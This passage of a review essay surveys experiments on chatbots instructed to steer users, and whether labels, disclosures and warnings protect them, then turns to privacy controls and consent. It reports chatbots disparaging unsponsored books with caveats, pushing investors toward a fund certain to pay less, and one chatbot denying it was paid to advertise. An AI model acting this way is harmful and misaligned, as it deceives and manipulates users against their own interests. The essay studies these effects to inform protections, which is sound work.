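Labels may have done so little partly because much of the steering happened in the descriptions of books without a sponsor. The chatbots often added caveats to these books or described them in a few flat words, while descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Of the 11 tactics the researchers tracked, caveats and flat descriptions were the most strongly linked to shoppers choosing a sponsored book. These links are correlations, since the chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation. But if they reflect cause and effect, a "Sponsored" label misses much of the steering, because it warns the shopper about one book and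 gives her no reason to doubt what the chatbot says about the other four.

The chatbots also used almost the same tactics with labels as without them. Occasionally they even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

### What shoppers noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, which books they thought the shop had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Labels raised detection accuracy from 17.9% to 35.1%.

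The scores are low mainly because most people reported no bias. Without labels, only 22.3% reported any, and with labels, 39.9% did. Those who reported bias were usually right about which books the chatbot had promoted.

Surprisingly, 60% of people reported no bias after a warning and a screen full of labels. Some probably overlooked the labels. Others may have seen them but not thought of openly labelled promotion as "bias", so more people may have known about the promotion than their answers indicate. The survey had no question about whether people had seen the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people registered which books had sponsors but did not use that fact to judge the chatbot's arguments.

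Participants also chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, both before and after the researchers revealed the experiment's purpose. In all three groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by about five points after the reveal. The fall was as large among people who had seen labels as among those who had not, so participants apparently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels. The new element may have been the word "manipulation", since the researchers now presented the chatbot's behaviour as a danger rather than as ordinary advertising.

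Five points is still a small change. In the group with labels, about 155 of the 400 participants first decided to keep their book, and only 23 of those switched to the dollar. The rest may have been happy with their choice. The catalogue contained popular, well-rated books, and a reader who takes a sponsored thriller over another thriller is not obviously worse off. To find out whether labels protect people from harm, researchers need to test them on choices where one option is wrong.

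### When following the advice costs money

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave investors a choice between two funds, one of which was certain to pay less. Each investor first decided how much of a 100-unit allowance to invest in each of six periods. Both funds tracked the same imaginary share index and differed only in their fees. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the total at the end, while fund B charged 6 units per purchase and took 3%.

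An investor who puts in *x* units each time ends up with an amount proportional to (*x* − 2) × 0.91 in fund A and (*x* − 6) × 0.97 in fund B. The index multiplies both amounts equally, so market luck cannot change which fund is better. Fund A is better if *x* is 66 or less, and fund B is better if it is 67 or more. Choosing the wrong fund could make only a small difference, since someone who invested all 100 units in fund A would end up with about 2% less than in fund B. But that loss was certain, whatever the investor's taste for risk.

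Some investors got advice from a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, a small, fast model. The researchers randomly assigned it to promote either the better or the worse fund. Other investors got advice from a person who earned a bonus if the investor chose a particular fund. The table shows how many investors chose the better fund.

| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
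|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser, interest disclosed | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. The chatbot with no disclosed interest raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one.

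Greubel and colleagues expected investors to be more sceptical of a chatbot from a bank with a financial interest in their choice. Another participant played the bank and received a bonus if the investor took the fund that the chatbot promoted. Yet when the chatbot promoted the worse fund, disclosing the bank's interest improved choices by only 0.8 points (standard error 4.0). The 95% interval runs from about −7 to +9, so disclosure might have undone almost a third of the harm or made it somewhat worse.

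The disclosure was also vague. Investors learned that the bank's bonus depended on their choice but not which fund triggered it, though they could have guessed that it was the one the chatbot recommended. The disclosure also came with the bank's name, which may have made people who trust banks trust the chatbot more. The experiment did not test a more specific notice, such as "your bank earns more if you choose this fund", which might work better.

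The disclosure did not clearly backfire, whereas human advisers' disclosures did in the dice experiments by Sah and colleagues. This fits the idea that few people worry about disappointing a chatbot.

The chatbot was more persuasive than ordinary people, by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and 13.6 points when promoting the worse one. Professional advisers were nearly as persuasive as the chatbot when promoting the worse fund, and the difference was not significant. That comparison is less certain because only 200 investors talked to a professional.

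The chatbot also swayed investors who could choose well on their own. Among those who had invested enough for fund B to be better, 87.7% chose it without advice, but only about 48% did after a chatbot had argued for fund A. Some of those who chose fund B without advice may have looked only at its lower percentage fee and not worked out the total, but this group was still more likely to choose the better fund without the chatbot.

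### Labels that people miss

A label only helps people who see it. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that inserted product recommendations into its answers. They had 179 people use either this chatbot or a version without ads for tasks such as planning meals or writing a cover letter, and told them that the study was about the chatbot's personality.

For 58 of the participants, every answer that contained an ad also had a small blue "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner. Half of them (29) didn't notice the label, and four clicked on it. The chatbot mentioned products almost eight times per conversation on average, so they had many chances to see it. Many participants noticed brand names but took them for ordinary suggestions. One said the chatbot must have mentioned two course providers because they were popular and trustworthy.

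The label did affect attitudes. People who saw labelled ads trusted the chatbot less and found it more intrusive. People who saw unlabelled ads from GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models, rated it more credible than a chatbot with no ads. The researchers did not ask anyone to buy anything, so the study cannot show whether lower trust would have changed purchases. They also tested only one label, modelled on those in search engines, and more people might notice a larger one above the answer.

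Participants were much more willing to talk to the chatbot than to click on its label. About 18 of them asked it about the ads or told it to stop. Conversation could be a useful way to offer controls, but only if the chatbot answers honestly. When one participant asked whether it was being paid to advertise, it said no.

Liao and colleagues showed 303 people an AI-written search summary containing an ad in one of four positions, with or without a disclosure. Those who failed to recognise the ad were more inclined to buy the product. Their failure to recognise it may not have been the cause, since someone who already likes a product may be slower to see its description as an ad.

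Users might notice ads more often if they knew what to look for. In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) suggest watching for disclosure text, sudden changes of tone and products that few people have heard of, since a chatbot may mention well-known brands simply because they are common in its training data. The last tip is risky because famous brands can afford to advertise too, and a user who followed it would be least suspicious of the companies with the largest budgets.

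### Labels that name the author

Other labels only mark the text as written by AI. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as paying salaries to college athletes. A third of them read that an expert AI model had written it, a third that a human policy expert had, and a third saw no label.

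The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Support differed by only 0.11 points between people who saw the AI label and people who saw no label, with an interval from −1.73 to 1.96. This is stronger evidence than the bookshop result that a label does little, because the AI label removed at most a little under a fifth of the messages' effect, while the bookshop labels could have removed a third.

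*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports the same for conversations. A chatbot that argued for a policy raised support by 12.6 points without a notice that the user was talking to an AI, and by 13.1 points with one. The researchers could rule out the notice changing the result by more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the notice, 97.8% remembered it afterwards.

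These labels may still change how people see a text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found that AI labels made content seem less accurate but had limited other effects. Gallegos and colleagues found no significant change even in perceived accuracy. Their messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, which readers may find convincing regardless of who wrote the messages.

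There is little reason to expect a label of this kind to protect people from steering, because it doesn't mention any. People and AI models can both write honest or dishonest arguments. A user of ChatGPT already knows that she is talking to an AI, but she needs to know whether someone has paid for the answer. Greubel and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act generally requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but that this does not reveal whose interests the system serves. The studies of author labels therefore provide little evidence about whether disclosing an interest would work.

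### Warnings and training that helped

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, report the clearest success for a warning. Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot instructed to change their political views. Some first read a brief warning that people can instruct chatbots to persuade and that chatbots may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their beliefs by 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%). It did not significantly reduce their trust in generative AI more broadly.

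*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* also found that disclosing the intent to persuade reduced persuasion, while the AI notice alone did not. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who spent about 15 minutes playing a language model in training were then less susceptible to AI persuasion in several realistic scenarios. Neither their self-rated AI literacy nor their trust in AI explained the improvement, so it is unclear what the exercise taught them.

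*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that political ads tailored to the reader's personality kept an advantage even when people were warned about them. An earlier paper, *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021), tested a way to help people recognise such ads for themselves. Its two experiments, with 828 people, had participants reflect on their own personality by filling in a short questionnaire. However, people who recognise a tailored ad may still be persuaded by it.

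A brief warning halved persuasion in politics, but a warning and labels had little effect in the bookshop. Chance is unlikely to explain results this far apart. The bookshop warning also told people that the chatbot would promote something, so the difference isn't simply that only one warning mentioned persuasion.

A warning's content may affect how well it works. The political warning described a tactic, the selective use of information, that people could look for in the answer itself, while the bookshop labels pointed to a product. A warning that the chatbot might talk down unsponsored books would have been closer to the political one, but the researchers did not test it.

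The task also differed, because people who talk about politics usually already have an opinion and can resist by keeping it. A shopper with no favourite has to pick a book, and she may have little to go on besides the chatbot's descriptions, so distrusting them does not help her choose a different one.

The political warning may have partly changed what people said rather than what they believed. The political experiments relied on people to report their own beliefs, and after reading a warning about manipulation, some may not have wanted to admit that a chatbot had changed their minds. The shoppers, by contrast, made a choice that they expected to have consequences. It would be worth testing the political warning on a real purchase before relying on it for advertising.

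A general warning can also do harm if it makes people ignore good advice. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning halved the chatbot's influence in the fund experiment, whichever fund it promoted. If the chatbot promoted the better fund nine times out of ten, about 82% of investors would choose well without the warning and only about 73% with it. The warning would improve choices only if the chatbot promoted the worse fund more than about 45% of the time. Labeling only the sponsored answers avoids this problem in principle, since users can go on trusting the rest, but such a label is closer to the kind that had little effect in the bookshop.

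Users can also try to change the answer. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested a short request, about 30 tokens (some 20 words), that a user can add to a conversation. The request removed the bias toward sponsored products in all 12 models, with the important exception of harmful sponsored products. The test involved no shoppers. To benefit, a person would have to suspect steering, know the trick and remember to use it, so it is another protection for people who are already alert.

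### Did people give up resisting?

People might follow a chatbot despite a label because they did not notice the label, noticed it but thought the advice was good, or noticed it but saw no point in resisting. Only the last reason would be resignation about steering, and none of these studies measured it.

The studies of author labels can largely rule out that people missed the label, because almost everyone remembered or believed it. The messages persuaded them anyway. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, half the participants missed the label, and inattention is probably a large part of the explanation for the search summaries too. It is hard to tell whether inattention mattered in the bookshop and the fund experiment, because the published results don't show how many people had the disclosure in mind when they chose.

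None of the studies can rule out that people thought the advice was good. Greubel and colleagues show that the advice was bad for everyone the chatbot steered to the worse fund, but these investors may well have believed it. Investors who talked to the bank's chatbot rated their satisfaction with its advice at 3.76 out of 5 when it promoted the worse fund and 3.98 when it promoted the better one. People who followed the advice only because resistance seemed pointless would probably have been less satisfied.

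Shoppers also chose between a book and a dollar, and those who had reluctantly given in to the chatbot should have been glad to take the money. Before the researchers revealed the sponsorship, 38.7% of people in the group with labels kept their book, compared with 30.3% of those who had used the neutral chatbot. The difference was not significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons, but its direction weakly suggests that shoppers were not resigned.

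Distrust of a chatbot does not show whether a label would weaken its steering. Zac and Gal gave 265 people 15 euros to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Those who used a chatbot trusted it less than others trusted ordinary search, and found the task harder, yet they spent more. With a chatbot set up to push expensive products, they spent over a euro more on average, for clothes with no better ratings. There was no label, and participants did not detect the steering, so they had no particular attempt to resist. The result therefore does not establish that people give in to an adviser they distrust. They may have doubted chatbots in general and still liked the clothes they chose.

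To identify resignation, researchers would have to ask people, before they see any recommendations, whether they want to control what influences their choices and whether they think they can. If labels helped people who thought they could resist but not those who thought they couldn't, resignation would be a plausible explanation for the difference. Asking only afterwards would be less useful, since people who had followed a sponsored recommendation might call resistance futile to excuse their choice.

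A single session may also be too short for resignation to develop. The Chinese smartphone users who gave up on privacy mostly did so after years of attempts that seemed to achieve nothing. One participant in the study by Tang and colleagues repeatedly asked the chatbot to leave product links out of a cover letter, but the final version still mentioned a website. The participant was still objecting when the session ended after about half an hour. Someone who had this problem every day might eventually stop asking.

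## When do people still use privacy controls?

People who never open a privacy menu often refuse data collection when a company has to ask them and refusing is as easy as accepting. Their inaction therefore often comes from how much effort the choice takes or how it is designed, rather than from a settled attitude.

The best evidence predates today's AI assistants. It comes from cookie banners, which websites use to ask permission for tracking, and from a prompt that Apple added to iPhones in 2021. If people accepted tracking because they liked what they got in return, or because they were sure that refusing was useless, moving a button should hardly change their choice.

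### Moving the refuse button

Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, tested how the design of consent pop-ups affects acceptance among 40 people in the United States. Participants installed a browser extension that added pop-ups to the websites they normally visited, and they responded to each of eight designs four times. When the first page had an "accept all" button but no "reject all" button, the acceptance rate was 22 to 23 percentage points higher than when it had both. Participants could still refuse on a second page, but 93% of their interactions never went beyond the first.

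Afterwards, the researchers showed participants a record of their answers. Eleven disagreed that it matched their ideal settings, and another 11 agreed only somewhat. Participants most often attributed the mismatch to the design of the pop-ups. Resignation also played some part, since some participants did not believe the controls were meaningful. Most participants were young and had a degree, and the researchers had told them to answer according to their preferences, so they may have paid more attention than people usually do.

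Few real websites made refusing that easy. Of 680 popular British sites that Nouwens and colleagues checked, only 12.6% let visitors reject everything in as few clicks as it took to accept everything. Regulators have since punished designs that make refusing harder. *Cookiescanner* (2023) mentions a €150 million fine for Google, which had put the option to refuse behind an extra click.

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, ran three experiments with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. In one, some visitors saw a notice with a box for each type of cookie, such as analytics or marketing. The boxes were pre-ticked for some of these visitors and empty for others. The researchers compared the results with about three million choices logged by Cookiebot, a company that supplies such notices to other websites.

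| Share who accepted everything | Boxes empty at first | Boxes ticked at first |
|---|---|---|
| German shopping site | 0.16% | 83.55% |
| Cookiebot's data, 2,000 sites | 5.59% | 98.84% |

The figures for the shopping site cover only visitors who accepted or refused everything. Many others ignored the notice. Among all visitors, about 30% of mobile users and 10% of desktop users accepted everything when the boxes were ticked, compared with fewer than 0.1% when the boxes were empty.

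Most people apparently pressed "Submit" without changing any boxes. Visitors who left the boxes empty counted as refusing, and those who left them ticked counted as accepting, so the 99.84% refusal rate does not measure how many people object to tracking. The visitors who did change the boxes are more informative. Among those who saw ticked boxes and either accepted or refused everything, about 16% unticked them all. Among everyone who saw ticked boxes, including those who ignored the notice, only 6.9% unticked even one.

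Even when the notice had equally prominent "Accept" and "Decline" buttons, more visitors accepted than declined. Some of them may not have minded tracking, but others misunderstood the choice. When Utz and colleagues asked visitors what would happen if they clicked "Decline", 28 of the 94 who answered expected to lose access to the site, 17 expected parts of it to stop working, and 12 expected it to carry on as if they had accepted.

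Only those 12 respondents sound resigned. The other 45 overestimated what they would lose by refusing, and a website could correct that by stating that it works even if visitors refuse. But fewer than 1% of eligible visitors took the survey, so the numbers only illustrate the range of beliefs.

### Apple's tracking prompt

Since April 2021, an iPhone app has had to ask permission before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites. It must use Apple's standard window, which has one question and two similar buttons, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow". Developers can add a line of explanation, but Mohamed, Arunasalam and colleagues note in *ATTention Please! An Investigation of the App Tracking Transparency Permission* that Apple has rules against using it to coerce people. Apple also forbids apps from withholding features from users who refuse, or asking them again. Before the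 change, apps could track anyone who had not found and changed a setting on the phone.

Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023) measured the effect in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, using records from a company that buys advertising space in apps. In the United States, the share of ad space on Apple devices that came with a tracking identifier fell from 73% before the prompt to 18% afterwards. On Android phones, which had no such prompt, it stayed at about 94%. The fall was smaller in most of the other 18 countries they studied. The smallest was 24 percentage points, in Indonesia.

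Their figures for March 31, 2022 allow a more detailed breakdown for American adults. The percentages are shares of ad space, so heavy app users count for more.

| What the user had done | Share |
|---|---|
| Refused for every app, in the phone's settings | 46% |
| Refused when an app asked | 32% |
| Had not yet had a request from the app | 4% |
| Allowed tracking | 18% |

About 78% had therefore refused in one way or the other. A year earlier, when people could refuse only through the phone's settings, 21% had done so. Opinions of tracking are unlikely to have changed that much in a year, so many people who had left the old setting alone must have disliked tracking or been willing to refuse it.

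The same breakdown helps explain why published refusal rates differ. Among people who saw a request, 64% refused, but that figure leaves out everyone who had already blocked all requests. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) cites early estimates from 60% to 95%. Refusal rates also depend on when they were measured. AppsFlyer (2024), which measures advertising results for app makers, reports that users have become steadily more likely to allow tracking since 2021.

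The stated purpose also affects whether people allow tracking. In *Ask App Not to Track*, DeGiulio, Lee and Birrell (2021) had 950 iPhone users try a news app that displayed a copy of Apple's prompt. Half allowed tracking when the app said it would use the data to choose better articles, but only 36% did when it said it would share the data for ads elsewhere. Almost the same share allowed tracking when the text stressed the benefits of allowing it (42.3%) as when it stressed the drawbacks of refusing (42.2%). Apple's fixed format may leave developers little room to push people toward "Allow".

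Apple's permission prompts are not worded neutrally. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) point out in *ATT vs. Personalized Ads* that Apple uses the word "track" in the prompt for other companies' apps but asks about personalized ads in the prompt for its own. "Track" sounds more threatening, and some people may have refused permission because of the word.

### Did resigned people refuse?

Kraft and colleagues did not ask about resignation, but a rough calculation suggests that many resigned people refused tracking. In the 2022 Annenberg survey, 74% of American internet users were resigned. If the same was true of the people Kraft and colleagues studied, the other 26% could account for at most 26 points of the 78% who refused. At least 52 of every 74 resigned people, or about 70%, would then have refused.

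The result holds up fairly well under a stricter definition. If only the 46% who said that trying to protect one's data makes no difference were truly resigned, then by the same reasoning at least 24 of every 46, just over half, refused. Both calculations assume that iPhone users resemble the people in the survey and that shares of ad space roughly match shares of people. Neither assumption is exactly right, but the errors would have to be large for refusal to be rare among resigned people.

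People can apparently believe they have little control over their data and still tap a button that offers some. Tapping it takes almost no effort, so even a small chance that it works is enough reason to do it.

### What refusing achieved

Refusing tracking partly worked. Kollnig and colleagues compared versions of 1,759 British iPhone apps from before and after Apple's change. Of the older versions, tested on a phone that allowed tracking, 26% sent out Apple's advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. None of the newer versions sent it when tested on a phone set to refuse tracking.

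The loss of data also affected advertisers. *Privacy Regulation and Targeted Advertising* (2024) reports that the click rate for Facebook ads that depended on data from other apps and websites fell by 37.1% relative to ads that relied less on such data.

Other data collection continued. The typical app contained three pieces of tracking software both before and after the change, and the share of apps that sent out details such as the phone's model rose from 60.2% to 74.5%. Companies can combine such details to recognise a phone without the identifier, a technique known as fingerprinting. Apple prohibits it, but Kollnig and colleagues found nine apps that used a shared identifier from a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers reported this to Apple in November 2021, and some apps were still fetching an identifier from the same source in February 2022.

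Apple's definition of tracking also leaves out much of what a company does with data from its own apps, including Apple's own advertising. Refusing permission had some effect, but it did not end all tracking.

### Defaults and information

Apple changed the default and informed people at the same time, so we can't tell from its results which mattered more. *Privacy nudges for disclosure of personal information* (Ioannou, Tussyadiah and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 54 papers on privacy nudges, which are changes to how a choice looks or works that leave every option open. The average effect was 0.32 standard deviations, which means the average person who got a nudge would move further in the intended direction than about 63% of people who did not.

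Default nudges had an average effect of 0.41 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.59), and information nudges had one of 0.18 (0.06 to 0.31). It is unclear whether defaults work better, because the differences between types of nudge were not statistically significant and few of the papers tested defaults. Researchers also appear to have published successful experiments more often than failures, so the true effects may be smaller.

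Nudges to reveal more had a significantly larger effect (0.33) than nudges to reveal less (0.20). Companies that want more data may therefore have an easier task than designers who want to protect people.

These effects are much smaller than the effect of ticked boxes on the German shopping site. Many of the experiments measured what people told a website about themselves, and sharing information that way usually takes some deliberate action. On a cookie banner, a person can give away data just by leaving a box ticked.

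### When control makes people less careful

Having a privacy control can leave people more exposed than having none. In experiments by Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013), reviewed by Ioannou and colleagues, people who had more control over the publication of their information became less concerned about privacy and more willing to reveal sensitive details. People who decide what to publish still don't control who reads it or what readers do with it, so if they feel safer and reveal more, strangers may learn more about them.

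Likewise, a user who has turned off training on her chats with an AI assistant might feel free to describe her illness in detail, although the company's staff may still read those chats for other reasons.

*Disclose with Care* (2026) found a similar problem with chatbots that conduct interviews. In an experiment with 188 people, some participants could freely edit their answers after the interview but weren't shown which details were risky, and they sometimes added new personal details. Another group used an AI tool that pointed out names, places and other identifying details and suggested replacements. Those participants removed significantly more identifying information.

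Control does not always have this effect. Ioannou and colleagues also describe an experiment by Peer and Acquisti in which people revealed less after learning in advance that they could change their answers. Knowing this seems to have made them see the questions as more sensitive.

### Privacy settings in AI assistants

On most AI assistants, people who don't want their chats used for training have to find a setting to turn it off, as iPhone users had to do to limit ad tracking before 2021. Few seem to have used it, at least for their most personal chats. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) examined how different controls affected people's willingness to use a chatbot for emotional support. Among participants who saw a training opt-out, 14% said they had used one in earlier emotional conversations.

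Participants preferred chatbots that let them delete conversations. Their odds of being more willing to use a chatbot were about 69% lower with a training opt-out than with a button for deleting a conversation. The odds were about 75% lower with a setting that kept all processing on the user's own device, though this would arguably protect people best. Participants' comments suggested that they understood these controls poorly and felt betrayed. The opt-out may also have put people off by reminding them that the company would otherwise train on their conversations.

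Deleting a chat is easier to understand than many other privacy controls, and the user sees the chat disappear. But she can't see whether the company has kept a copy, so the visible result can give her false confidence.

Even people who know about a setting may not think to use it. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a small study of students who tried a simulated chatbot with built-in privacy tools. Two students mentioned opting out of training as a way to protect themselves before the trial, and only one did afterwards, although most said they wanted such tools.

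A privacy setting also has to stay as the user left it. One Reddit user in the study by Ali and colleagues complained that a ChatGPT policy update had turned data sharing back on after they opted out. The user may have been mistaken, but anyone who believes this has happened has less reason to opt out again.

Some people try to change settings by asking the chatbot, as participants did in the advertising experiment by Tang and colleagues. A company could let the chatbot change settings, but the app should show the actual setting before and after the request, in case the chatbot agrees without changing anything.

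### What a resigned person can use

A control would be easier for a resigned person to use if she had to decide only once, refusing took no more effort than accepting, her choice lasted, and she could see that it had worked. Existing controls have some of these features but not all.

| Control | One decision? | Equal effort? | Lasting effect? | Visible result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie banner with no "reject all" on its first page | No, one per site | No | Until the site asks again | No |
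| Apple's prompt | One per app, or one for the phone | Yes | Yes, the app can't ask again | No |
| ChatGPT's training setting | Yes | No, training is on by default | For new chats, unless the user rates an answer | No |
| Deleting a chat | No, one per chat | No, keeping it takes no effort | Yes | Yes, but only on the user's screen |

The evidence is strongest for making refusal as easy as acceptance, because Nouwens and colleagues changed where the option to refuse appeared and little else. The evidence for letting people refuse everything in a single decision is more indirect. After Apple introduced its prompt, the share of Americans who refused for the whole phone rose from 21% to 46%, although they could have answered each app separately. Kraft and colleagues suggest that some people may have grown tired of the requests. If so, fatigue led them to protect themselves more, because one switch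 stopped both the requests and the tracking.

The evidence that a privacy choice must last comes mainly from users' complaints, but the reasoning is simple. If a person has to refuse again after every update, refusing takes effort each time instead of once.

Most iPhone users refused tracking without seeing a visible result, though one would seem to matter most to someone who doubts that refusing works. *DataCrumb* (Shalawadi, Hvítklett and colleagues, 2026) describes a device meant to make tracking visible, which lit up and beeped when software on a home network blocked a tracking request. Three student households each had the device for three days. The participants became more aware of tracking but also described fatigue. A single confirmation might be more useful than a stream of alerts, though the study did not test one.

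iPhone users may not have needed proof because Apple, not the app, withholds the advertising identifier. They could doubt an app maker's promises and still expect the refusal to work. An AI company could copy Apple's question and its two equal buttons, but it already has the user's chats on its own servers. A user who refuses training has to trust the same company that wants to train on them.

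## Does agreement count as consent if refusing seems pointless?

A click on "accept" is weak evidence of consent when the person clicking thinks refusing is pointless. She may know what the company will do with her chats, dislike it, and agree only because she expects it to happen anyway. Whether she consented depends on whether she could have refused and, if so, why she thought she couldn't.

Consent matters because it gives others permission to do things that would otherwise wrong us. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd writes that it "turns a trespass into a dinner party". In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) argues that most consent to data use is too defective to have this effect, although privacy law usually assumes that it does. If he is right, a company that relies on a resigned user's click lacks real permission to use the data, even though the user has given up trying to refuse.

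### What must be true of the person who agrees?

Philosophers commonly hold that valid consent must be informed, voluntary and competent. Solove adds that people need adequate choices and the ability to weigh the risks.

Some resigned users are well informed, but most are not, and they can't realistically fix this by reading more privacy notices. Solove cites a 2008 estimate that reading every relevant notice would take a person about 201 hours a year. The average notice had 2,514 words, or about ten minutes of reading at 250 words a minute, so the estimate implies roughly 1,200 notices a year.

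Understanding is harder still, because even experts can't fully predict what algorithms will do with personal data. This uncertainty alone doesn't make consent impossible, since patients consent to surgery without knowing exactly how it will go. But doctors normally tell patients the main risks, while chatbot users usually have to look for that information on a help page.

Scholars agree less about what makes a choice voluntary. In *Consent and Coercion*, Ferzan describes substantial disputes over which behaviour counts as coercion and so undermines consent. If only threats count, nearly everyone who accepts an assistant's terms does so voluntarily. If the lack of a reasonable alternative also counts, the answer depends on what the user would lose by refusing. Someone who asks Meta AI for recipes can easily stop, but the woman in the Chinese study who needed to be visible on platforms to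 find clients could not simply leave them.

### When the user is wrong about refusing

Suppose a patient agrees to an operation because he thinks the hospital will operate even if he refuses. He knows the risks, and nobody has threatened him. A surgeon who learns what he believes should correct him before operating, because his agreement doesn't express a decision about the operation.

An AI company rarely knows what a particular user believes, but surveys show that many people doubt they have any control. If users wrongly think refusing is pointless, the company can easily correct them by stating beside the switch that refusing works and what they would lose by refusing. The company has a stronger duty to do so if it caused the mistake, for example by renaming a setting so that users could no longer find it. If a user's experience with other companies taught her that refusing is pointless,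 this company may be blameless, but her click is still weak evidence of what she wants.

Resignation does not always invalidate consent. As explained earlier, a user has reason to refuse only if *p* × *v* (the chance she thinks refusal has of working, times its value to her if it works) is greater than *c* (the burden of refusing). Setting *p* to 1 tests whether resignation decided the matter. If *v* is less than *c*, she would have accepted even if she were certain that refusal would work. If *v* is greater than *c*, she accepted only because she expected refusal to fail.

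Many resigned people may pass this test. In the 2022 Annenberg survey, at least 31% of those who took the supermarket discount were both resigned and in favour of trading data for benefits.

The test has a gap, though, because the company often sets *c*. It could get almost anyone to accept by charging enough for refusal. These people would not be agreeing out of resignation, but their agreement might still not be free. European regulators have spent several years on this problem.

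### Is defective consent worth anything?

Richards and Hartzog, in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, argue that consent can be defective because it is unwitting, coerced or incapacitated. The resigned user doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, because she knows she is agreeing, is capable of deciding and may not have been coerced. Her consent is closest to coerced consent when she has no acceptable alternative.

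Their conditions for good consent apply better to the resigned user. They think consent is most valid when people rarely have to choose, can easily imagine the possible harm, and have reason to take the choice seriously. A resigned user has usually faced hundreds of prompts about harms that are hard to picture, and she has little reason to take another one seriously if she thinks her answer will make no difference.

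Richards and Hartzog call consent that falls short of these conditions "suspect" rather than void, and they explicitly reject abandoning consent altogether. Bietti goes further in *Consent as a Free Pass* (2020). In a passage that Solove quotes, she argues that the platform economy lacks the conditions that allow consent to change what is morally permissible.

If Bietti is right, a company that uses people's chats after they click "agree" does the same wrong as one that never asked. This is plausible for users who would have refused if they had thought it would work. But this view also discounts the consent of people who understood the deal and wanted it, and a company can't tell the two groups apart by their clicks.

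Solove's answer is a middle category. He calls most privacy consent "murky" and would let it authorise only a weak, limited use of data, subject to four duties:

- The company must ask in a suitable way, with stricter methods for riskier uses, and without trickery.
- It must not use the data in ways people would not reasonably expect.
- It must be loyal, which means putting the user's interests before its own.
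- It must not expose users or society to unreasonable risk.

The second duty would affect AI assistants most directly. Solove gives the example of a company that announces in its privacy notice that it will train AI on people's data. If people would not reasonably expect the training, neither the notice nor a click on "accept" would be enough. A 2024 Consumer Reports survey of over 2,000 American adults suggests how far expectations can differ from practice. Christakis reports in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* that 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health information, and only 5% accepted its sale or sharing for purposes such as targeted advertising.

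Murky consent is a good fit for a company that can't tell resigned users from willing ones. If the company uses data only in ways that would be acceptable even to someone who had given up objecting, it does little harm when it mistakes a resigned user for a willing one. Willing users miss out on deals that depend on riskier uses of their data, but they keep most of the service.

Consent still adds something to these duties, because a user who refuses can stop even the uses they permit. A critic could object that it seems redundant if a company must be loyal and avoid unreasonable risks whatever the user clicks. The more serious weakness is that Solove wants the limits to stay uncertain, so that using data feels "like walking a minefield". That might make companies cautious, but it could also favour large ones that can afford lawyers. Solove himself says the scheme would fail without rigorous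 enforcement.

He is also too pessimistic about asking people directly. He argues that clear opt-in consent can make matters worse, because companies that hold a record of it may feel entitled to do more with the data. That may happen, but strict consent rules can also hold companies back. Guggenberger (2024), in *Consent as Friction*, reports that strict consent requirements for biometric data kept several leading technology companies from launching intrusive facial recognition. When Apple made apps ask before tracking, most Americans refused.

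*What makes personal data processing by social networking services permissible?* draws on contractualism, the view that an act is permissible if it follows principles nobody could reasonably reject. It concludes that regulators should stop trying to ensure autonomous consent and instead make sure people get options that they will use to advance their own and common interests. This would shift attention from the user's state of mind to the choices she faces. A good option that resigned users predictably ignore would not meet this standard, because people must be expected to use it.

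### The case for taking "accept" at face value

Adults make many choices with poor information and few alternatives, and we usually respect them. Solove accepts much of this argument. Some people want to trade their data for discounts or free services, and a government that overrode every flawed choice would have to manage almost every use of data. He compares the limits he wants to food law, which lets people buy unhealthy food but not tainted food.

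Contract lawyers have a further reason to judge agreement by what people do, since nobody could otherwise rely on a contract without investigating the other person's state of mind. Under the "objective" approach, which Solove discusses, someone who voluntarily acts as if she agrees is bound, whatever she privately thinks. A user who reads that ChatGPT shows ads, sees that she can turn them off, and keeps them to get more messages has surely consented to seeing them.

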